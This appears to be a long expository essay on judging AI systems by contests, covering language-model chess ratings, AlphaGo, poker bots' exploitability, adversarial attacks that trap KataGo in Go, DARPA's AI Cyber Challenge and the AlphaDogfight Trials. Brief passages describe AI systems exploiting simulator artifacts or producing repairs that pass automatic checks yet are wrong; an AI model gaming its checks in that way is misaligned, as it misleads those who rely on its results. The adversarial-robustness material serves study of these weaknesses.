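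Kai Laskos had been using a rule of thumb that implies the opposite. It treats CCRL ratings and those of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, as equal at 2800, and counts each CCRL point as 0.70 of a FIDE point. An engine rated 2300 on CCRL would then have a FIDE rating of 2450, so its CCRL rating would be too low. Applied to the organisers' estimate for o3, which is 1,114 points below 2800, the rule gives about 2020. That is hard to believe, since o3 gave away its queen on move 12 in a final. The rule is for strong engines and probably fails this far down the scale.

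An engine's rating on the human scale also means little unless we know what hardware it ran on, because an engine calculates more on a faster computer. A contributor to *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019) would have bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, but on Minic if it had the hardware used in the top engine championship.

Separate groups of human players also have different rating scales. The median player on Lichess has a rating close to 1500, largely because Lichess starts everyone there. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives the average on chess.com as 611. Scales can also drift apart over time. Regan mentions players who retire with more points than they started with, and events such as wars and pandemics that keep groups from playing each other.

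Even on one site, a program's rating can depend heavily on whom it plays. Google DeepMind trained a chess network that chooses its moves without searching ahead. On Lichess it reached 2895 against people but only 2299 against other bots, according to Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Lichess (Blitz)*. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives the same network a rating of 2682, estimated from games against Stockfish set to different levels. The two Lichess ratings differ by 596 points, and a player with that large an advantage over an opponent is expected to score about 97%. The rating against bots alone would therefore have greatly understated the network's strength against people.

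### Language models at chess in late 2026

Language models have improved a great deal since the exhibition. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led ChessBenchLLM's public ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, with a rating of 2243. The site converts this to a FIDE rating of roughly 2132, the level of a strong club player. GPT-6 Astra had 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1867, while o3 had 1334.

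The ranking is better anchored to human ratings than the exhibition was. ChessBenchLLM includes Maia networks and a stronger engine called Eubos, all with ratings from thousands of games on Lichess, as well as a random mover with an assigned rating of 400. It gives no FIDE estimate for models rated below 1715, including o3, because the survey used for the conversion does not cover lower ratings.

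The ratings are still uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, and the 95% interval for its rating ran from 2038 to 2449. Ratings also depend on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1963 at high and 623 at medium. Results can also differ widely between tests. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated 1587 on ChessBenchLLM at its high setting. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the two sources nearly agree, with 2201 and 2178. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their figures with ratings for fast games, in which the median grandmaster is rated 2730, so the best general-purpose models were still well short of that level. Their own system reached 2697, but it combines a language model with a specialised chess network.

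ChessBenchLLM predicts that the models will do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. This prediction is plausible, but DeepMind's network did much better against people than against bots.

The ranking also includes GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older model that OpenAI released in 2023. Its rating of 1643, from 118 games, implies an expected score of about 0.86 per game against o3. If these ratings are roughly right, the exhibition's winner was not the best language model at chess, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was stronger and had not entered.

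A strong field can mislead in the other direction. Chessdom gives the minimum rating for entering the top engine championship as an estimated 3000. If that figure and the organisers' rating of 1686 for o3 were on the same scale, o3 would score on average about one point in 1,900 games against the weakest engine admitted. Even the engine that finished last there would play far better than the winner of the Kaggle exhibition, and better than any human.

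### Why the inference held for AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, is the best-known system to beat the other machines and then the best people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), by its developers at Google DeepMind, reports that it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

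Silver and colleagues knew how strong their field was because its best programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had earned strong amateur ranks by playing people on an online Go server. The 494 wins alone would not have shown this, just as o3's sweep did not show how strong its field was. A program that beat Crazy Stone and Zen almost every time was clearly well above ordinary club players and might be as strong as a professional.

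By Elo's formula, AlphaGo's 494 wins in 495 games against other programs imply a lead of about 1,080 points over the average opponent, but two more losses would have reduced that to about 890. To measure the margin better, its developers gave the other programs four free moves at the start, a handicap that human players also use. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against a third program, Pachi. A score such as 77% measures a difference much better than a near-perfect one. If AlphaGo had won 75% of its games against Crazy Stone instead, its estimated lead under the handicap would have changed by only about 20 points.

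The developers tested AlphaGo against Fan, a professional, before they published. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of five faster informal ones. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 points. Ten games are too few to estimate that lead precisely, but Fan had a rating from play against other professionals, and the developers used it to set the zero point of their scale for all the programs. The Kaggle exhibition had no entrant with a known rank among human players and no match against a person.

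Even this evidence did not establish that AlphaGo would beat Lee, who was much stronger than Fan. DeepMind improved the program during the five months between the Fan and Lee matches, so Lee played a different version from the one that had beaten the other programs. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move to which AlphaGo responded badly. AlphaGo had lost only one of 495 games against other programs, and that record gave little reason to expect that a person could find such a move.

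## Beating other programs and being hard to beat

A program's contest record is an average over the opponents that happened to enter. Using it to predict results against skilled people assumes that they will give the program about as much trouble as those opponents did. Lee Sedol gave AlphaGo more trouble than other programs had. The assumption was false for at least one champion program in each of poker, StarCraft and Go, and poker researchers have also calculated how badly such a program could lose.

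### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that gives the probability of each action in every possible situation. A best response to a strategy is whichever strategy wins the most against it on average. Take a two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses. Let u(b, s) be what strategy b wins on average from strategy s, and let v be what b's side would win if both played perfectly. The exploitability of s is then

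max over all b of u(b, s) − v.

If the players swap sides equally often, v is 0, and exploitability is simply what the best response wins.

In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a round, a program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. A program that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The game's equilibrium strategy, playing each option a third of the time, has an exploitability of 0 because no opponent can beat it on average.

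Suppose four programs hold a tournament, one that always plays rock and three that always play scissors. Rock wins every match. A program that always plays paper then joins. It beats rock but loses to all three scissors programs, so rock still finishes first and paper finishes last. If the equilibrium program entered too, it would break even with every opponent and finish level with the scissors programs, behind rock, although it is the only entrant that nobody can beat on average.

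A program's tournament score is its average result against the field, while its exploitability is its result against the opponent that does best against it. As opponents, skilled people fall between these two. Unlike most programs, they deliberately look for weaknesses, but they may not find them.

### Where cycles occur in real games

Real games are less cyclic than rock-paper-scissors, but researchers disagree about how much less. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split any set of match results into a transitive part, which ratings can represent, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. If a player has probability p of winning, the log-odds of that win are log(p/(1 − p)). Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results exactly only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. Rock, paper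 and scissors fail this test and all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give a real cycle from Go. One AlphaGo variant chose moves with the help of its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used its policy network, which suggests promising moves. The value variant won 70% of its games against the policy variant, the policy variant won all its games against the older program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value variant. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues add that including many copies of an opponent that a program beats can inflate the program's rating, so which program ranks first can depend on the mix of opponents.

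Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, hypothesize that cycles are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards perfect play, where skill matters more than style. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at each level.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous cycles exist, including one of at least 2^1000 strategies in Go. Each strategy in the proof uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is, then wins or loses according to a prearranged table. Nobody plays like that in earnest, so the proof is weak evidence about serious competition. To test how cycles vary with skill, they also generated about 1,000 programs per game, mostly by varying the depth and random seed of standard search algorithms, and played them against each other. Cycles were most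 common in the middle of the skill range and rarer near the top.

*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same bulge at middle ratings in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess from an online platform. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) treats many real games as largely transitive and attributes Elo's weakness to its assumption that rating gaps add up.

If the hypothesis holds, cycles pose little risk to the winner of a very strong field. But the Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and the sampled programs came from a few families of search algorithm. None of the programs had trained to beat a particular opponent.

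### Claudico against four professionals

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards and share up to five public cards, which the dealer reveals in stages. They bet in up to four rounds and may bet any number of their remaining chips. Before the first round, one player must put in a fixed stake called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. Researchers usually measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

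The game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for a computer to find an equilibrium directly. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes the three steps that many of the strongest programs used instead:

1. Build a much smaller game by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes.
2. Compute an approximate equilibrium for the smaller game.
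3. During play, match each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game and look up what to do.

These programs met in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a machine-only contest. Tartanian7, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the no-limit event in 2014 and beat every opponent by a statistically significant margin. Its successor, Claudico, distinguished between more hands and recalculated its strategy for the last betting round while it played. *LIFE is NOT Chess*, an article from PSC, the supercomputing centre that ran the calculations, says Claudico could easily beat Tartanian7.

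The poker program Claudico played four of the world's top ten specialists at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Each played 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers had a second professional play the same hands with the two sides' cards swapped. The professionals won 732,713 chips in total, an average of 9.16 chips per hand, or about 92 thousandths of the 100-chip big blind.

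Carnegie Mellon's announcement of this result, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called it a "statistical tie". Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as on the very edge of statistical significance.

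If Ganzfried's figures come from ordinary two-sided tests, they imply a 95% interval that barely includes zero. It runs from Claudico being better by at most about 17 thousandths to the professionals being better by 180 to 200. Calling the result a "tie" is therefore misleading, because it suggests evidence that the sides were equal. The best estimate was a clear loss for Claudico, though the match was slightly too short to rule out luck by the usual standard.

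It was a respectable loss, though. For comparison, Ganzfried cites two matches between human specialists, each of 15,000 hands. Two of Claudico's opponents had won these, Dong Kim by 139 thousandths per hand and Doug Polk by 247. Claudico also finished 80,482 chips ahead of one of the four professionals, Jason Les. Polk judged it a good player but not a top-notch one. Later that year Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, presented it as the world's strongest program for this form of poker, and it may well have been. The championship had correctly identified a family of programs that came near expert level, but it did not show how experts would attack them.

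One weakness was the third step, matching real bets to those in Claudico's smaller game. Suppose an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options in the smaller game were no bet and a bet of a quarter of the pot. Claudico treated the bet as no bet with probability 1/6 and as a quarter of the pot otherwise. Either way, it recorded the wrong pot size, and the error could grow as the hand went on. In one hand it folded after putting in about half its chips, because it had recorded putting in far fewer. It needed roughly a 25% chance of winning to justify continuing, and it had about 33% against the cards its opponent actually held.

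Other programs were seldom designed to exploit such mistakes. Ganzfried says they too mostly played fixed approximations of an equilibrium, whereas the best human specialists adapt and target the smallest weakness they notice. The professionals had also been able to watch Tartanian7 play beforehand. Claudico's builders had tested it only against programs, and Ganzfried admits they had no idea what to expect.

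Claudico's developers also adjusted its play partway through the match, stopping it from making very large bets in the last betting round because it was choosing poor hands to bluff with. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' own analysis, Claudico had been making money from those bets.

### How much a perfect opponent could win

The four professionals won 92 thousandths, but a perfect opponent might have won far more. Nobody could compute a best response in a game this large, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an approximation called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against a program, but at any point it can look up what the program would do with every pair of private cards the program might hold.

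1. At the start of a hand, local best response treats every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 pairs in a full deck, less those containing a card it holds itself.
2. Whenever the program acts, local best response multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the program would raise with two aces 90% of the time and with a weak hand 10% of the time, a raise makes the aces nine times as likely relative to the weak hand as before.
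3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance p of winning if neither side bets again.
4. It compares its options, counting a fold as 0. A call is worth p × pot − (1 − p) × cost of calling. With 300 chips in the pot, 100 to call and a 40% chance of winning, that is 120 − 60 = 60 chips.
5. For each possible bet, it works out the chance f that the program would fold, and its own chance q of winning against the hands that would not. The bet is worth f × pot + (1 − f) × [q × (pot + bet) − (1 − q) × (cost of calling + bet)].
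6. It takes the most valuable option, or folds if none is worth more than 0.

Local best response uses only legal poker actions, so a true best response must win at least as much on average. The average winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Local best response looks only one action ahead. Against a program that always calls, a true best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was slightly ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round to bet, it won 49. They got their highest figures against real programs with the same restriction.

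They tested two programs from earlier competitions and the second- and third-place programs from 2016. The table gives each program's losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Local best response may only fold or call | It may also bet the pot or all its chips | It may choose from 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
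| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because it pays the big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the rest. Each of these programs lost more than four times that much to an opponent tailored to exploit it. These weaknesses were far larger than the differences measured in the 2016 competition, where less than 24 thousandths separated the top three programs in any of their matches with each other.

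The order changed as well. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but Act1 was harder to exploit. The contest's own order also depended on which programs remained in the field. Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 came first by total winnings. A second scoring rule removes the poorest performer round by round. The university's announcement, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016), lists Baby Tartanian8 third under that rule, although Lisý and Bowling list it as the winner under both. Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8 but expected it to be highly exploitable, since its builders had simplified its strategy to meet a storage limit.

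Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. The two Hyperborean programs lost about 4,000 even in the table's middle column, where the bets were already in their smaller games and so could not be mistranslated.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished all hands but covered very few bet sizes. Local best response won 2,403 from it by using bet sizes the program didn't cover. When restricted to the covered sizes, local best response lost 536, although a full best response under the same limits would have won 90. A program that local best response fails to beat may therefore still have a weakness that the method is too crude to find.

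Exploitability also poorly predicts how a program will do against people. Local best response had access to a program's whole strategy, while the professionals saw only Claudico's bets and whatever cards it showed. Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, but if it was about as exploitable as the programs they did test, the professionals won roughly a thirtieth of what they could have. They may also have missed its biggest flaw. Polk thought Claudico's main weakness was the mistranslated bets, which a player can notice at the table, but the errors from grouping hands are much harder to see without access to the strategy.

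### Why Libratus beat the programs and the professionals

In January 2017 Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played four professionals over 120,000 hands and won more per hand than Claudico had lost. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* confirms that the win was statistically significant. Libratus also beat Baby Tartanian8, so the strongest program now beat the professionals too.

Libratus differed from Claudico mainly in how it handled the parts of the game that Claudico had approximated. Claudico recalculated its strategy only for the last betting round, and its method assumed that the opponent had played as predicted up to that point. If that assumption was wrong, the new strategy could be easier to exploit than the original. Libratus began recalculating earlier in the hand, with a method designed to avoid this problem, and used the opponent's actual bet instead of substituting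 a similar size it had already analyzed. Between days of play, it also computed responses to bet sizes that the professionals had been using against it.

These changes addressed the problem that Ganzfried had ranked first after the 2015 match. The builders also had 80,000 hands of professional play to learn from. Lessons from an earlier program's loss to professionals therefore contributed a good deal to Libratus's win. Four professionals could not find enough to exploit in 120,000 hands, but that does not show that Libratus's exploitability was low.

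### An early attack in StarCraft

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and train an army. Programs had competed at it for years when Song Byung-gu, a former world champion, played four of them at Sejong University in Seoul in 2017. According to Lee's Korea Times report, *'AI still has long way to go'*, they were the university's own MJ bot, Facebook's CherryPi, the Norwegian program TSCMOO and ZZZKBot, which had won the programs' championship. Song beat all four in a total of 27 minutes, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*, even though TSCMOO made 19,000 actions a minute and top players manage about 600.

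Chris Coxe, who wrote ZZZKBot, had predicted this. In a questionnaire for the *AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition*, he called the program a "cheesy N-trick pony" that "would be useless against humans". Its trick was to attack very early. A player can train a few cheap, fast units before building almost anything else and send them across the map while the opponent is still developing its economy. An unprepared opponent loses within minutes, but if the opponent spots the attack and holds it off, the attacker is usually far behind because it gave up its own growth to attack.

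Such a strategy can finish first among programs because many of them had no good defence against it, and a program without one loses the same way in every game. Coxe also tailored ZZZKBot to its opponents. It chose among several kinds of early attack based on its opponent's name, and the 2017 version also adjusted its choice using its record of past wins and losses. Some rival programs learned between games too, but Coxe notes that an attack could keep working against slow learners for dozens or even hundreds of games before it clearly stopped.

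People learn faster than programs do. Coxe writes that once a program's weakness becomes known, even quite weak players can beat it consistently. Song thought the programs' play was stereotyped.

The programs were also weak, so the match does not show how much this problem contributed to their losses. MJ bot had lost most of its practice games against 20 human players, and Song partly attributed his four wins to how few companies and laboratories were working on StarCraft. Better programs might have beaten Song despite being predictable.

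AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built for the sequel StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level in 2019. It earned that rank by playing people, so the rank is direct evidence of its skill against humans. A program that practises only against its latest version can learn to beat that version while forgetting how to handle older styles. To address such cycles, AlphaStar practised against a league of opponents that included its own earlier versions and programs called exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. It also started from human games, which gave it strategies that people use.

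Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this should work because a program that learns to beat opponents covering all the styles at its current level has to get better overall, whereas one that practises against a single style may just move around the cycle. Even so, large-scale training does not remove every weakness. They mention that people found exploits in OpenAI Five, a leading Dota 2 program.

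### The circular trap in Go

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, seemed too strong to have such trouble. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and users set how many positions it examines, known as visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that with 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

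Wang and colleagues built a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see how the network worked inside. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too soon by passing. This worked mainly when KataGo was not searching ahead, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

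A second adversary, trained against the repaired version, was much harder to stop. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where one move takes over an hour on good home hardware. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet it played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. It resembles the newcomer in the rock-paper-scissors tournament that beats the champion and finishes last.

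People could copy the trick. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's closest rivals therefore shared the flaw, so a contest among these programs was unlikely to reveal it.

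Ordinary games against people had not revealed the trap either. Go players had practised against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had found the trap before their program did. A good record against people, too, covers only particular opponents, and it may last only until somebody finds a weakness.

Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence against the spinning-top picture, because KataGo beats professionals but loses to a program that amateurs can beat. The picture can still be right, but in the strictest version of the hypothesis, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so players who form a cycle must share a layer. KataGo, the adversary and an amateur would then all belong to the same wide part of the spinning top. The narrow part begins close to perfect play, and a program can be far better than every human while still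 being far from perfect.

### Repairs to KataGo

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but adversaries that trained further against the newer versions learned to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the later work. Every adversary in the table except the first had extra training against repaired versions of KataGo.

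| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, with ring positions in training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
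| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own version, after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that KataGo got worse. The repairs made attacks less reliable, especially when KataGo searched deeply. But none of them eliminated the vulnerability, and the later attackers mostly used new variants of the ring. Human players can hardly tell these variants apart and find them about equally easy to defend against.

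One attacker also found a new flaw, getting the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

For their second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat the attackers it had already faced, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The third repair replaced the type of neural network that all the vulnerable programs shared. The new program reached professional level but also fell into the ring trap.

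With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw. A program that plays only copies of itself may never learn about a mistake that neither side can exploit. That would also explain why more self-play made KataGo stronger in ordinary games without removing the flaw.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has beaten KataGo without the trap. The South Korean newspaper article *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

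Shin played with a handicap of two free stones, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds a move. The newspaper describes the second game as a careful defence of the initial lead, in which Shin settled much of the board in the opening and played the endgame accurately.

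The three games suggest that KataGo was about two stones stronger than the best human player under those time limits, though three games are too few for a precise estimate. A few years earlier, a Go expert who knew about the ring gave KataGo nine stones and won. The versions and settings differed, but no single rating for KataGo could have predicted both results.

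## Rules, tasks and interfaces built for machines

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with two free stones and far more time to think, and any fair account of the match mentions both advantages. Contests built for machines have handicaps too, but these are easier to miss because organisers create them through the rules, the software and the choice of problems. Four kinds of condition can favour a machine or hold it back:

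- the tasks that organisers choose, and those they leave out
- the information that the machine receives
- how fast and how directly it may act
- what earns and loses points

### Planted flaws in real software

In August 2025, seven autonomous systems competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. They spent about 143 hours searching open-source programs for flaws and trying to repair them without human help, using language models together with older tools such as fuzzers. The programs were real and included the network analyser Wireshark. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, contrasts them with the "contrived computer architecture" of the 2016 contest.

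Most of the flaws were artificial, however. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers wrote them by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that they could not have been in the language models' training data. Members of the winning team, rival teams and the organising company wrote the study, with access to the contest's full database.

DARPA has published two versions of the results. The systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), according to the slides Carney used to announce the winners. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers found and repaired did not change, so the shares rose to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although the corrected announcement describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The systems repaired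 80% of the flaws they identified.

In these percentages, a flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so they are a poor guide to how many flaws a single system would find.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, including one that the software's maintainers had found and fixed in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the systems had repaired 12 of them.

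The cost of about $152 is the hardest figure to interpret. DARPA's announcement calls it the average cost per competition task. Carney's slides define it as the cost per success, and a success could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The slides put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Even if all seven systems had proved, repaired and bundled all 63 planted flaws and judged all 13 bug reports, they would have had only 1,414 successes. Adding the real flaws does not bring the total to 2,360. The $152 figure must therefore be based on a count that includes duplicates or on only part of the cost. Spending on language models alone was $82,000, which would pay for a more plausible 540 successes.

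The full $359,000 works out to about $6,650 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, although several teams often paid to find the same flaw. Neither figure includes the engineers' work over two years.

DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. The comparison is weak because a bounty usually pays for finding a new flaw in a product that people use, while a team in the contest could succeed by correctly judging someone else's report.

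### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The contest measured how many flaws a system could find and repair unattended, within a fixed time and budget, when software could check the results. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, using a harness, a small program that feeds input to one part of a larger one. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had no harness. A contest of this kind could easily miss a mistake in the rules about who may read which records, because such a mistake might not crash anything.

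In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems were also given the recent code change to examine. This is realistic, since human reviewers often check one change at a time, but it makes the search much easier. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems solved 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing did not, 15 of them in these challenges.

Zhang and colleagues measured the tasks' difficulty by running standard tools on them. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when given an input that triggered each one. They conclude that a system that reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. Like the do-nothing score from 2016, this gives a baseline for judging the ranking without involving a person.

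Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams' scores to systems that broke down. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems partway through. A person running either system could have cleared the disk and restarted it, so the ban on human help made these systems look worse than they would in ordinary use.

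The scoring may also have made some systems look better than they were. A repair had to stop the crash and pass the project's tests, but the contest did not check whether a careful programmer would accept it. Experts who reviewed Claude Code's repairs for Zhang and colleagues rejected 20 of the 53 that had passed every automatic check. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. The finalists generally did better, though about 16% of Team Atlanta's repairs and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong.

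Critical infrastructure relies on open-source software, and finding and repairing its flaws is slow, expensive work for a limited number of specialists. DARPA wanted tools that would help them, so its case for the design does not depend on a comparison with people. The organisers used real projects and tied tasks to ordinary events in software development, such as a new release or a bug report. They gave three times as many points for a repair as for a proof, because a repair saves a developer more work, and required the finalists to release their systems to the public. The average repair took 45 minutes. These results are more useful to a maintainer deciding whether to try such a tool than a match against a human team would be.

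No person attempted the same tasks, so the results cannot show how the systems compare with people. Skilled reviewers with the same week and tools might have found 95% of the planted flaws, or 30%. The real flaws allow a limited comparison, since people had apparently missed most of them, but nobody knows how many people had looked at that code or how hard they had tried.

DARPA also reports that the share of planted flaws found rose from 37% in the 2024 semi-final to 86% in the final. The systems probably improved, but the organisers changed the tasks and rules between the two rounds, so the rise does not measure how much the systems improved.

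### A simulated dogfight against an F-16 pilot

An obvious remedy is to add a human opponent. DARPA did this in August 2020 at the AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight companies first flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) describes a round-robin with 20 test cases per match. Falco, a program from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, won. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Falco then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

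The pilot, call sign Banger, was an instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. The score was probably not luck, because a program only as good as the pilot would win all five fights in just one match out of 32. Falco was better at this simulated game, but the game differed from air combat in ways that helped Falco.

Falco received exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft throughout the fight, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. Banger fought through a virtual-reality headset. A pilot in a real aircraft has to keep the opponent in sight, judge its speed and direction by eye, and guess what it will do when it is out of view.

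The simulation also replaced the ordinary gun with an imaginary cone, one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, in front of each aircraft's nose. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside this cone, which was only about 50 feet across at the far end. Exact data and fine control are especially valuable for this task, and the programs never had to learn when to fire.

The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco's usual tactic was to fly straight at its opponent, shoot, and turn away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict the angles from which they may shoot, which rules out head-on attacks. The simulation did not enforce these rules, and both sides routinely broke them. But Banger said that years of training under the rules made him uncomfortable with such attacks,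 and that the program exploited this.

The training rules would not apply in a real war, so Falco's tactic might be a good one that pilots have trained themselves out of using. But a collision in a simulator destroys no aircraft and kills nobody, and a program trained in one may learn to accept risks that no air force would. Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, raised another possibility in remarks quoted by The Next Web (2020). He said Falco might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

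Reaction speed seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to adjust theirs about fifty times. He said the slower rate made Falco's flying smoother and its aim better.

Some conditions favoured the pilot. Banger did not have to endure the acceleration of hard turns, which in a real aircraft would have affected him but not a program. Unlike Falco, he could also adapt between fights. In the last fight he dived towards the minimum permitted altitude, where earlier programs had often crashed, but Heron had already fixed that weakness. The match lasted about ten minutes, so he had far less time to look for other weaknesses than the professionals who played 80,000 hands against Claudico.

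The match therefore measured Falco against human skill only within the simulation, because including a human did not make the simulation's perfect data or artificial gun more realistic.

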